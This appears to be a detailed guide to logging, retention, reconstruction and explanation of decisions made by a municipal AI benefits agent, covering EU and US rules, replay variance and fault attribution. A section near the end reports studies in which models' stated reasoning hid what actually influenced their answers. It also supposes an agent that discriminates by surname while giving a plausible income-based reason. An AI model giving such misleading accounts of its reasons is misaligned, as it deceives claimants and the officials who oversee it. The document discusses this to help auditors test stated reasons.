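Researchers and companies published many designs for agent records in 2026, but only some include measurements. *AuditWeave* (2026) is a software library that chains the events in a workflow. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a computer separate from the agent's to record every decision to allow or refuse a tool call. Its chain covers hashes of the content, so an operator can erase personal data and still verify the chain. *Mandato* (2026) would check each action against a digitally signed mandate and keep a chained record of the result.

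| Proposal | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Prototype on invented workloads, plus 38 events from a real coding agent | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Benchmark on one laptop | About 174 microseconds per request with one tool call |
| *AuditWeave* | Benchmark over 10,000 events on one processor core | About 22 microseconds per event |
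| Zhang | Working software, with simulated attacks | Under 1.3 milliseconds for a typical action |
| Kainan and Hershman | Components described but not reported in operation | None |
| *Mandato* | Evaluation plan with targets | None |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Conceptual framework without experiments | None |

The figures are not directly comparable, because *ATI* also verifies identities and Zhang's software also enforces limits on what the agent may do, but they all show that the delay is tiny. *AuditWeave* takes 93 times as long as adding an event to a plain list, but still less than a thousandth of a second for all 40 steps. A single model call usually takes seconds. Zhang's software handles about 400 actions a second, so it could record the benefits agent's 3,200 daily steps in eight seconds. A supplier therefore has a weak case for refusing tamper-evident logging on the grounds that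 it would slow the agent down.

The tests leave out much of what a city needs to know. Most of them ran on one machine with invented events, and *ATI* includes no measurements under heavy load or with thousands of agents. The tests also do not show whether a caseworker who has never seen the system can use the trace to answer a claimant's question.

*Mandato*'s evaluation plan includes the test that would be most useful to a city. Its developers intend to restart their software and cut off its decision service in the middle of runs, then count how many calls lack a record. Their target is zero. Before accepting the benefits agent, the city could run a similar test on 100 closed claims, interrupting the recorder at a random step in each and checking that every gap either stops the recommendation or is marked in the trace.

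## Setting retention periods and deleting records

Once the city has a full trace of every claim, it has to decide how long to keep the traces. If it deletes them too soon, a claimant who appeals late can't use them. But traces also contain payslips and medical letters, and the GDPR does not let the city keep those indefinitely in case they prove useful.

The city can set retention periods for each kind of record separately. It lists the records that it and its suppliers hold and looks up the legal minimum and maximum for each. It then finds the last date on which someone could challenge the decision, sets a period that runs past that date, and chooses the event that starts the period.

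The retention period should start on the date of the decision letter. This is easy to get wrong because storage software usually deletes files according to their age. Suppose the agent processes a claim on 3 March, the officer asks for more payslips, and the refusal goes out on 20 April. If the period is counted from the file's creation, almost seven weeks of it will have passed before the claimant has anything to appeal against.

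### Six months for logs, ten years for documentation

Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, also only for logs under their control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

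Under Article 18 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*), the provider must keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Mahale points out that this is twenty times as long as the retention period for the record of what the system did.

The ten years start when the system goes on the market or into service, regardless of when the disputed decision was made. If the benefits agent enters service in January 2028, the provider's duty to keep the documentation ends in January 2038, only a few weeks after a claim decided in late 2037. The provider keeps these files for the authorities rather than its customers, and national rules determine how they stay available if it goes bankrupt, so the city should ask for its own copy.

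The July 2026 amendment postponed all these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems but did not change the retention periods. Mahale notes that people have had a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions since August 2026, so for sixteen months they can ask about a decision even though the Act did not require anyone to keep its log.

The EU AI Act's paragraph on deployers' logs contains no separate retention period for public authorities, though some compliance sites give them a longer minimum. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12 logging recordkeeping deployer obligations* wrongly puts the minimum at one year for EU institutions and deployers that exercise public authority, citing Article 26(5), which is about monitoring. Another guide on the same site, *EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide*, cites the correct paragraph and gives only the six-month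 minimum.

The mistake matters even though it leads to longer retention. If a city tells claimants that the AI Act requires it to keep their data for a year, it is giving them a false legal reason, and it will need a valid one if anyone objects.

### A refusal appealed after eight months

Six months is a minimum, and appeals can arrive later. In Great Britain, for example, a claimant normally has one month to appeal against a housing benefit decision, and a tribunal can admit a late appeal for up to 12 months after that. Suppose the city has the same rule.

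On 10 January 2028 the city refuses a claim. The claimant is in hospital until the summer. Whoever set up the city's storage entered the Act's six-month minimum as the retention period, so on 10 July the software deletes her trace and the integrator's matching log. She appeals on 10 September, eight months after the refusal, and the tribunal accepts her reasons for being late.

The case file shows that her landlord's letter arrived in time. The technical documentation, which the integrator must keep for almost another decade, shows that the agent was designed to read attachments. Nobody can establish whether it read this one. The city sends the integrator a hold notice the same day, but the records that would show this have already been deleted.

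The deletion did not breach the six-month minimum. The claimant's lawyer could argue that six months was not "appropriate" for a system whose decisions people can challenge for 13 months. That argument seems right, but winning it would not restore the trace.

The claimant may still get her money, because the tribunal can work out the correct rent from the letter. People who never appealed lose more. If the agent was mishandling translated letters that January, the traces would have shown which other claims it got wrong, but the city deleted the traces in the same month.

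A retention period of 15 months would have avoided this. It covers the 13 months for appeals and leaves two more for an appeal to reach the housing team and for someone to stop the deletion.

Some disputes start even later. A claim for damages may be possible for years, and the city may decide in year three that it overpaid someone. In Great Britain, a council generally can't recover an overpayment caused by its own mistake if the claimant could not reasonably have known about it. A trace showing that the agent had the right letter but used the wrong rent could be the claimant's best defence. The city therefore needs some record of the run after 15 months, though it may not need the full trace.

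### American rules, and which are current

Organisations in the EU need a reason to keep personal data, whereas US federal agencies need authority to destroy records. That authority comes from a records schedule, which lists record types and their disposal dates and must be approved by the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA). NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024) explains that a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cannot provide this authority.

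On 22 May 2026, OMB rescinded its memorandum on security logs, M-21-31, and replaced it with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). Older guides cite M-21-31, which usually required keeping logs for 30 months, with 12 in active storage and 18 in cold storage.

Under the new memorandum, logs must be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable logs immediately, while retrievable logs may need an extra step, such as restoring them from an archive. The memorandum is not quite consistent, because its baseline requires six months of searchable logs but agencies only have to reach a maturity level that requires three. They have until about July 2027 to reach that level. The deadline is counted from when the cybersecurity agency CISA published its technical guidance, which *CISA Issues Logging Reference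 Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reported in August.

An agency should not rely on the new memorandum to start deleting event logs at 12 months. NARA's *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) authorises their destruction at 30 months and still defines them as the logs that M-21-31 requires. Vought warns in the memorandum that records schedules continue to apply. Keeping the logs for 30 months is the cautious choice until NARA updates the schedule.

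NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, is a better starting point for the benefits agent than the schedule for security logs. Those logs are meant to catch intruders, and their schedule excludes a system's data and content, which make up most of a useful trace. Under the guidance, a record made with AI generally follows the schedule for that kind of record, so a report written with AI has the same retention period as any other report. By that logic, a trace that an official relied on to decide a claim would follow the schedule for benefit files.

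Two passages in the guidance could lead an agency to delete the trace much sooner. The first states that an audit trail does not become a federal record merely because an AI system retains it, but does become one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. An agency might therefore delete a trace before a dispute makes it a record. The second lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. Someone could argue that nearly all of the agent's 40 steps are intermediary records and can be destroyed once the recommendation is on file.

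That would be a bad reading, because the guidance also tells agencies to consider whether they relied on the material in a decision, and their records policies must protect the rights of the people affected. But the guidance's list of common AI uses, such as research, summaries and first drafts, does not include agents that process claims. A federal agency with such an agent should ask NARA to approve a schedule that names the agent's traces. A city would look to its state's records law instead.

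California sets a longer minimum for employers, who must keep automated-decision data for at least four years under rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The previous period was two years, and the new one also binds hiring firms that act for employers, as J. J. Keller's *AI workplace protections California* explains. Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025) lists what applicants provide, information about them and the outcomes among the data covered. The rule would not cover housing claims, but it would cover a Californian city that used a similar agent to screen applicants for jobs in its housing office.

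| Rule | Record | Period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider's technical documentation | 10 years | Applies from the same date |
| M-21-31 | US federal security logs | Usually 30 months | Rescinded |
| M-26-14 | US federal security logs | 6 months searchable, 1 year retrievable | In force, with deadlines into 2027 |
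| General Records Schedule 3.2 | US federal security event logs | Destroy at 30 months, or later if needed | Still refers to M-21-31 |
| California employment rules | Employers' automated-decision data | At least 4 years | In force |

Periods for medical devices follow separate rules, as do those for tender files.

### The duty to delete

The GDPR sets no maximum retention period in months; the limit depends on the city's purpose for holding the personal data. Data minimisation limits the city to the data it needs for that purpose, and storage limitation requires it to stop holding the data in identifiable form once the purpose has ended.

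The AI Act's six-month minimum gives organisations a reason to keep logs for that long. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the minimum as a clear legal basis for a retention schedule, but adds that organisations must still weigh it against the nature of the data. The log periods apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, and the European Union's amended text repeats that the Act does not affect the GDPR. Data protection law could therefore in theory require deletion before six months, though this is hard to imagine for a decision that is still open to appeal.

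After six months, the city needs its own justification for keeping traces. An open appeal period is a strong reason, provided the city records that reason and applies it consistently. The possibility that old traces might help improve the agent is a much weaker reason, because the city could often use invented or anonymised claims instead.

Claimants can also ask the city to erase their data. The right has exceptions for data that a public body needs for its official tasks or for legal claims, so the city can usually refuse while an appeal is possible. Before agreeing to a request, the city should warn the claimant that she may be deleting her own evidence. The landlord and any lodgers named in the trace also have rights, and may have no interest in preserving it.

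A claimant can also ask the city to keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim. This is called "restriction", and it means that the city keeps the data but mostly stops using it. Few claimants will know this, so the decision letter could give the date on which the city will delete the trace and explain how to ask for more time.

### What partial deletion loses

The city can delete part of a trace and keep the rest. How well this works depends on what a later dispute is about.

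Hashes take up almost no space, but they are useful only if someone still has the document. If the claimant has kept her landlord's letter, its hash can prove that the agent retrieved the same file, but not what the agent did with it. A hash stored next to a claim number is normally still personal data, so a city that keeps only hashes has fewer duties under the GDPR but still has some.

Redaction preserves more of the record, but software that removes names and account numbers can miss other details that identify someone. A letter about a father of triplets with a rare disease may identify him even without his name. A more aggressive tool might remove the mention of the disease, which could be the reason he needs a spare bedroom. The redacted text will no longer match the original hash, so the trace has to record that someone changed it, when, and under which rule.

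The best partial measure for documents is to store a reference in the trace and leave the document in the case file. This fails if the case system deletes or replaces the document before the trace is deleted, so the system must keep every document at least as long as the last trace that refers to it.

A hold suspends deletion when a dispute or an investigation starts. It preserves everything in the records that still exist, including details that nobody yet knows are important. In the eight-month example, the hold came two months too late. If a claimant phones in month 14 because she thinks her rent figure is wrong, the city should hold that one trace without waiting for a formal appeal.

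For an incident, the hold has to cover every claim that might be affected. If a faulty model version ran for a month, that is about 1,700 claims. Most of those claimants have not complained, and the city is keeping their medical letters for longer because of a problem that may not have affected them. An official should therefore review each hold every six months to release the claims that turn out to be unaffected and to make sure that a forgotten hold does not keep records indefinitely.

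Holds also make the remaining traces unrepresentative. After 15 months, the only full traces left would be from disputed claims and incidents, so an auditor who studied them would greatly overestimate how often the agent made mistakes. To measure the ordinary error rate, the auditor has to sample claims before the routine deletion.

### Storage, privacy and staff time

The simplest policy would be to keep full traces for as long as the documentation. Mahale's specification includes a ten-year retention period, but the paper leaves open whether the GDPR would allow it.

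The benefits agent's traces take up about 25 GB a year, so ten years of them come to 250 GB. Amazon has for years listed standard cloud storage in Ireland at $0.023 per gigabyte a month:

250 GB × $0.023 = $5.75 a month, or $69 a year

That excludes backups and the small charges for reading files, but even if prices rose tenfold, the bill would stay below $700. Keeping traces for 15 months instead of six adds about 19 GB, which costs roughly $5 a year. The city in the eight-month example therefore saved at most a few dollars for each month of evidence it gave up.

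The experience of US agencies seems to contradict this, but they had to keep far more data than one agent produces. Their security logs cover whole networks, and much of the data had to be ready for immediate analysis. Vought found that the mass retention required by M-21-31 was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most of them. The cost of storage was not the only obstacle. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the logging deadline, and the first reason they gave was a lack of staff.

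Redacting traces by hand would also be expensive for the city. If an employee spent five minutes on each of 20,000 traces a year, the work would take 1,667 hours, or about one full-time job, and cost almost €67,000 at €40 an hour. Holds cost much less. If the city contests 400 claims a year and each hold takes ten minutes to place and release, the work takes 67 hours and costs about €2,700. The city cannot afford to have a person read every trace, so it should choose rules that software can apply.

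Privacy limits how long the city should keep full traces. A thief who got into the storage could take the full traces of 200,000 claims under a ten-year policy, compared with 25,000 under a 15-month policy. Because the software resends earlier material with each model call, the same medical letter may appear up to 12 times in one trace. With a ten-year policy, the city would also have to search ten years of traces whenever someone asked for a copy of their data.

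### A retention table for the benefits agent

The table below uses two stages. After 15 months, software reduces each full trace by removing the text sent to and from the model. The reduced trace keeps the steps, versions, times, document references, hashes and the figures used in calculations. If a dispute about an overpayment starts in year three, the reduced trace and the letter in the case file can still show that the agent retrieved the letter and calculated with the old rent. They can't show how the letter appeared in the model's input, so nobody could tell whether a badly worded instruction caused the error.

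The six-year period for case files is an assumption, and the city would replace it with the one in its national law.

| Record | Legal minimum | Clock starts | Proposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace, held by the city | 6 months | Decision letter | 15 months, then reduce |
| Reduced trace, held by the city | None after 6 months | Decision letter | 6 years |
| Case file | National law | Last decision on the claim | 6 years |
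| Integrator's operating log | 6 months | Decision letter | 15 months |
| Translation firm's log | Probably none | Date of the call | 18 months, by contract |
| Model developer's copy of the calls | Probably none | Date of the call | The shortest the developer offers |
| Rent tables, instructions and settings | None specific | Last claim that used them | 6 years |
| Technical documentation | 10 years, for the provider | System enters service | 10 years, or 6 years after the last decision if later |
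| Impact assessment and contract | National law | Last decision made with the agent | 6 years |
| Any record under a hold | None specific | Notice of the dispute or incident | Until the final outcome, then the normal period |

The reduced traces add about 4 GB a year. The two stages together would take up about 50 GB and cost about $14 a year to store.

Two rows are marked "probably none" because the AI Act's log duties bind the provider and the deployer of the high-risk system, and a translation firm that only supplies a component is usually neither. The firm could delete the records of its own steps the next morning without leaving a visible gap in the city's trace. Its retention period has to start with the call because it does not see the decision letter, and the extra three months allow for claims that take a while to decide.

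The model developer has the shortest retention period because the city's trace already contains the text of every call, and a second copy mainly adds risk. A city that distrusts its integrator might still want the developer's copy as a cross-check.

Software should delete a trace only if its retention period has passed, no hold applies and no appeal is open in the case system. It should then record the claim number, the deletion date and the rule it applied. Without that entry, a tribunal cannot tell a scheduled deletion from a lost or suppressed record. The entry should be kept until the case file is deleted.

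Deletion also has to cover backups. If the city keeps backups for three months, a trace that it deletes in month 15 survives until month 18, and restoring an old backup could bring back thousands of deleted traces. One solution is to encrypt each claim's full trace with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable at once. But losing a key early would also destroy the evidence, so the keys need a separate backup that is kept for a much shorter time.

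Before the first routine deletion, the city should test the process on ten invented claims, two of them with open appeals. A week later, someone should look for all ten in the city's storage, the backups and the suppliers' systems. The two with appeals should be intact, and the other eight should be readable only in reduced form.

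## Reconstructing and explaining a contested decision

The city has refused claim HB-20931, and the claimant complains that the benefits agent ignored her landlord's letter. The trace for her claim still exists, so an investigator can work out what happened. The city also has to explain the decision in a way she can understand, and sending her the trace would not do that.

### What the claimant can demand

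In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The claimant can ask the city, as the deployer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test refers to her own view of the harm, the city can't easily reject her request by arguing that the decision did little damage.

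Mahale points out that the right does not cover how the system produced its output, and that the provider owes the applicant nothing under it. The city could arguably comply by telling her that the agent recommended refusal, that an officer agreed and that her income was above the limit, without mentioning the letter. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, which this answer would not do.

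Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* presents the article alongside a recital on the right, which refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. A city might argue that its officers rely mainly on their own reading of the file, but it would then need records of that reading.

Mahale reads the right as already applying, but cities with existing systems can argue otherwise from the amended text on EUR-Lex. The rules that classify a system as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, and the provision on older systems limits the application of "this Regulation", which would include Article 86. As far as is known, no court has settled the point. A city would gain little by refusing to explain on this ground, because national law often requires reasons for refusing a benefit anyway.

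Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The main example of such a law is Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because a credit agency's software rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the City of Vienna rejected her application to enforce the ruling.

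The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A description of how the benefits agent normally treats letters would therefore not meet this requirement. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet it either, because neither is concise and intelligible, and a system's owner must explain it even if it is complex. The Court suggested that telling a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result may be enough.

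The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of the case, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. If the benefits agent's integrator calls its instructions to the model a trade secret, the city can't simply pass that answer on to the claimant.

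The GDPR right mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. After the SCHUFA judgment, it may also apply here if the officer simply approved the agent's recommendation.

The officer's role matters less under Canada's directive. From Level II upwards, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to tell clients how and why they were refused a benefit, without waiting for them to ask, and how to challenge the decision. A city elsewhere could do the same at little cost, since its software already records which claims it has refused.

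### From the complaint to an explanation

Suppose the refusal letter gives "income above the limit" as the reason. In this city, the limit depends on the rent. The agent calculated that the claimant could pay €640 a month from her income, which was more than her eligible rent of €610, so no benefit was due.

The investigator starts from that result and works backwards, because only a few of the 40 steps contributed to the €610 figure.

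| Stage | Record used | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the decision | Decision letter and case file | The landlord's letter arrived before the refusal |
| Check the evidence | Trace, and the hash printed on the decision letter | All 40 steps are present and the hash matches |
| Find the source of the €610 | Trace, steps 19 and 20 | The model sent the calculator the old rent of €650 |
| Follow the new rent | Translation from step 18 and the original letter | The original gives €720 from 1 April, but the translation omits the date |
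| Check the supplier | Translation firm's log for call 88213 | The firm's agent shortened the letter before translating it |
| Check the agent's instructions | Saved text of the model call at step 19 | The agent must use the rent on the claim form unless a document gives a start date for a new one |
| Check the review | Officer's screen and times in the case system | The screen showed the eligible rent but not the letter, and the officer signed after seven minutes |
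| Correct the result | Benefit rules and rent table of 1 April | Eligible rent is €680, so she should receive €40 a month |

The investigator needed the trace to find the translation from the case file, and the translation firm's log to find out how the date disappeared. If the firm had deleted its log, the city could still have corrected the claim, but it would not have known whether the same fault was likely to affect other letters.

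The city could then write to the claimant:

"We refused your claim because we calculated that your income covered your rent. A computer system recommended this and an officer agreed. The system read a translation of your landlord's letter that left out the date of the increase, and it used your old rent of €650. With the correct rent of €720, you qualify for €40 a month. We have changed the decision. If you think the new amount is wrong, you can appeal within one month."

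The explanation covers the system's role, the main elements of the decision, the data that mattered, and the effect of correcting that data. The city can compute that effect from the benefit rules without rerunning the agent.

The instructions make it likely that the missing date caused the model to use the old rent, but the trace shows only the model's inputs and outputs, so the letter doesn't claim this as the cause.

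The trace also doesn't show whether the process was a good one. Solozobov distinguishes records that let someone repeat a decision from records that let someone judge it. In one of his examples, a fraud system gives a payment a score of 0.72 and lets it through because human review starts at 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the investigator needs to know both the score and why someone set the threshold at 0.75. For the benefits agent, an investigator would need to know who decided that it should disregard a rent increase without a date, and why. The change log attached to the impact assessment should contain this information.

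### Why a replay can give a different answer

Running the claim again is an unreliable test of the decision, because the second run could differ from the first for reasons that have nothing to do with the claim. This applies even if the agent recommends refusal again, though the city may find that result reassuring.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text every time.

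In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), who sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at that setting and received 80 distinct answers. The answers first diverged at the 103rd token.

The cause was the way servers group requests. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the total. With only three significant digits, for example:

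(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

The differences inside a real model are far smaller, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different token and the rest of the answer may change, so the claimant's result could in principle depend on how busy the server was that morning.

When the experimenters used software whose arithmetic does not depend on the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical. The investigator would also need the original model version and the same type of chip and supporting software versions. That is realistic for an open model on servers that the city or its integrator controls, but the developer of a closed model may have withdrawn the version by the time of the appeal, and a replay on its successor would not test the original.

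External data changes too. If the agent looks up the claimant's income again in November, it gets November's figure, so the replay should take the results of tool calls and retrievals from the trace. It must also not repeat actions with real effects, such as sending a letter or making a payment. Under Mahale's specification, suppliers would declare in advance which tools are safe to run again.

Replaying the disputed step with its saved input is usually better than restarting the whole claim, because a restarted run may take another route and never reach that step.

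Suppose the investigator repeats step 19 a hundred times with the original translation, and the model chooses the old rent 92 times and the new rent eight times. The original choice was fairly typical, but claimants with identical papers could get different results. That is a reason to fix the agent even if most of its answers are right. The repeated runs cannot establish the correct rent, which depends on the landlord's letter.

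### Changing one step and running it again

To test whether the missing date mattered, the investigator adds it to the translation and repeats step 19 another hundred times. If the model now chooses the new rent 96 times instead of 8, the date almost certainly made the difference. If it does so only 11 times, the increase could easily be due to chance. Mahale would not report any effect smaller than the variation between replays with no changes.

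This works well when the investigator already suspects one input and the affected step comes right after it. Ranking all 40 steps by importance is much harder, because a change at step 3 can alter every later step.

Mahale's four-step chain, which showed why a log should record random choices, illustrates the difficulty. In a benefit claim, the retrieval step finds the letter (1) or misses it (0) with equal probability. A later calculation copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and takes the opposite value 10% of the time. The outcome is the average of these two values. The other two steps, one before the retrieval and one after it, do not affect the outcome. In the recorded run, the retrieval and the calculation both have the value 1, so the outcome is 1.

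The investigator can redraw the retrieval, meaning let it choose again at random, and measure the average change in the outcome. The answer depends on how the investigator treats the later steps:

- **Fresh choices.** The later steps choose again with new randomness. The retrieval and the calculation each average 0.5, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Mahale calls this the marginal total effect.
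- **The same random draws.** The later steps can respond to the change, but they reuse the random numbers from the recorded run. The calculation copied the retrieval in that run, so it copies it again. The outcome is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the effect is again −0.5. This is the total effect under common random numbers.
- **Later steps held fixed.** The calculation keeps its recorded value of 1 whatever the retrieval does. The outcome is 0.5 or 1, with an average of 0.75, so the effect is −0.25. This is the direct effect. The other −0.25 reached the outcome through the calculation.

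The first two methods agree about the retrieval but disagree about the steps that do nothing:

| Step | Fresh choices | Same random draws | Later steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant step after the retrieval | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculation | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When a replay makes fresh choices, redrawing the irrelevant first step also redraws the later retrieval, so the effect of the changed retrieval is wrongly attributed to the first step. More replays would not help, because the measured effects of the two steps are exactly equal on every run of this chain.

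Reusing the random draws solves that problem, but a result of zero still doesn't show that a step had no effect. Suppose the calculation happened to take the opposite value to the retrieval in the recorded run. Whenever the retrieval changes from 1 to 0, the calculation changes from 0 to 1, and their average stays at 0.5 because the calculation cancels out the retrieval's effect.

A measured effect of zero is even less informative for a tool that always returns the same output for the same input. If the investigator reruns the rent calculator with the same rent, it returns the same figure, so its measured effect is zero however much the claim depended on it. Most of the benefits agent's 18 tool calls are probably of this kind. For these, the investigator has to substitute a different output and see what changes.

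Two sound methods can also attribute the same outcome to different steps. Mahale compared common random numbers, the method that reuses random draws, with a rule from Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which picks the last step that still has a measurable effect. In 60 runs of the four-step chain, Shah's rule always picked the calculation step, while common random numbers showed the largest effect at the retrieval step in 52. Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became settled, while Mahale's method identifies which step's own action made the difference. If different companies supply the two steps, the choice of method could determine which company pays, so the contract should specify in advance which question the analysis must answer.

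Percentages of blame are even riskier. A retrieved letter might directly support a claim but also cause a later fraud check to raise a flag. In a version of the chain with opposing effects like these, the retrieval had a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through the later step, for a total of 0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 gives 133% as the share of influence that passed through the later step, which is meaningless. The city should ask for the separate effects, with their signs.

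Reusing random draws is also harder with real text than with a chain of ones and zeros. A sampler in effect divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and as wide as that token's probability, and the random number picks a point on the line. If the investigator's change makes an early token slightly more probable, every later segment moves, and the same number may pick an unrelated token. In simulations with 100,000 tokens, where the two sets of probabilities differed by 18% (total variation distance), the same number picked the same token as little as 0.4% of the time. The best possible method of matching the two runs picked the same token 82% of the time, but it needs the original probabilities, which few logs contain.

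Mahale has checked these methods only on artificial examples with known answers. The paper also proposes a test of whether ordinary monitoring records identify the steps that mattered, but nobody has run it on a live system. For a single appeal, comparing 100 runs with 100 runs is more practical and easier to explain to a tribunal. This comparison can mislead when two faults jointly cause the error. If the agent used the old rent only because the date was missing *and* the instructions rejected undated increases, correcting either fault fixes the result, so each appears to be the whole cause.

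### Tests of automatic fault-finding

An investigator might prefer to give the trace to another language model and ask which step went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together, and people labelled the agent responsible and the step of the decisive mistake. Language models then tried to identify both by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving the section to be searched.

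The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Mahale cautions that the headline accuracy is an average over four test conditions, but identifying the agent was still far easier than identifying the step.

*AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model for this job, using failed runs whose steps were corrected until the run succeeded and successful runs with planted faults. On the benchmark from the earlier study, the model outperformed much larger general-purpose models by up to 18%. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, looking for a correction that repairs the failed run. These methods rely on knowing what a correct result looks like. That is easier for a coding task with a test than for a disputed claim, where the correct result may be what is in dispute.

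Current models may do much better than the older ones in the 2025 benchmark. A city can test the tool on its own agent by planting faults in closed claims and counting how often the tool finds them. Until then, an automatic answer such as "step 18" is a useful place to start reading. A caseworker can check it in minutes by opening the translation and the original letter side by side.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

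The agent may have written its own explanation in the trace, such as "increase has no start date, current rent applies". Whoever writes the letter to the claimant may be tempted to copy it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured option C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for the changed answer.

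In a benefits office, the equivalent worry would be an agent that treats a claim differently because of the claimant's surname or district, then writes a plausible explanation that attributes the decision to income.

Later work was more encouraging about difficult tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) likewise found that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to monitor. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a long rent calculation than to a quick judgement about whether a letter is credible. These experiments do not show how reliable a developer's summary of the reasoning is.

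The city can test a stated reason the way it tests any other suspected cause. If the agent wrote that the increase had no start date, the investigator adds the date and repeats the step. If the model still chooses the old rent, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. To look for hidden reasons, the investigator can change a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the surname, and see whether the recommendation changes.

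The reasons in the decision letter should include only facts and rules that the officer has checked. The agent's own account can stay in the trace.

### A drill with 60 decisions

The city should check whether it can reconstruct its decisions before an appeal requires it to. It can hold a drill before it accepts the agent and repeat the drill every year.

Someone outside the housing team should draw 60 decisions at random from the list in the case system, because a draw from the trace storage would never select a claim whose trace is missing. For the acceptance drill, the city can use closed claims that the agent has processed in testing, with officers reviewing the recommendations as they normally would.

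An investigator who did not work on the claims receives only the claim numbers. For each decision, the investigator has two hours to:

1. name the versions of the model, instructions and tools;
2. trace every figure in the decision letter back to its source;
3. list the documents that the agent retrieved and show which ones reached the model;
4. show what the officer saw, and when the officer signed;
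5. write an explanation of no more than one page.

A second person then checks the explanation against the records. The decision counts as reconstructed only if the investigator completed all five tasks without help from the integrator's engineers.

If 5% of all decisions were impossible to reconstruct, the chance of drawing 60 good ones in a row would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

If the investigator reconstructs all 60 decisions, the city can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. With 20,000 claims a year, that could still leave almost 1,000 decisions that nobody can reconstruct. To show that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence, the investigator would need to reconstruct 299 decisions without a failure.

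A good supplier could also fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass a 60-decision drill only about 55% of the time. If the city instead draws 93 decisions and allows one failure, it gets the same 95% assurance, and the same agent passes about 76% of the time. The city has to choose the rule before the draw. If it starts with 60 decisions, finds a failure and then adds 33 more to try to pass the agent, the 95% assurance no longer holds.

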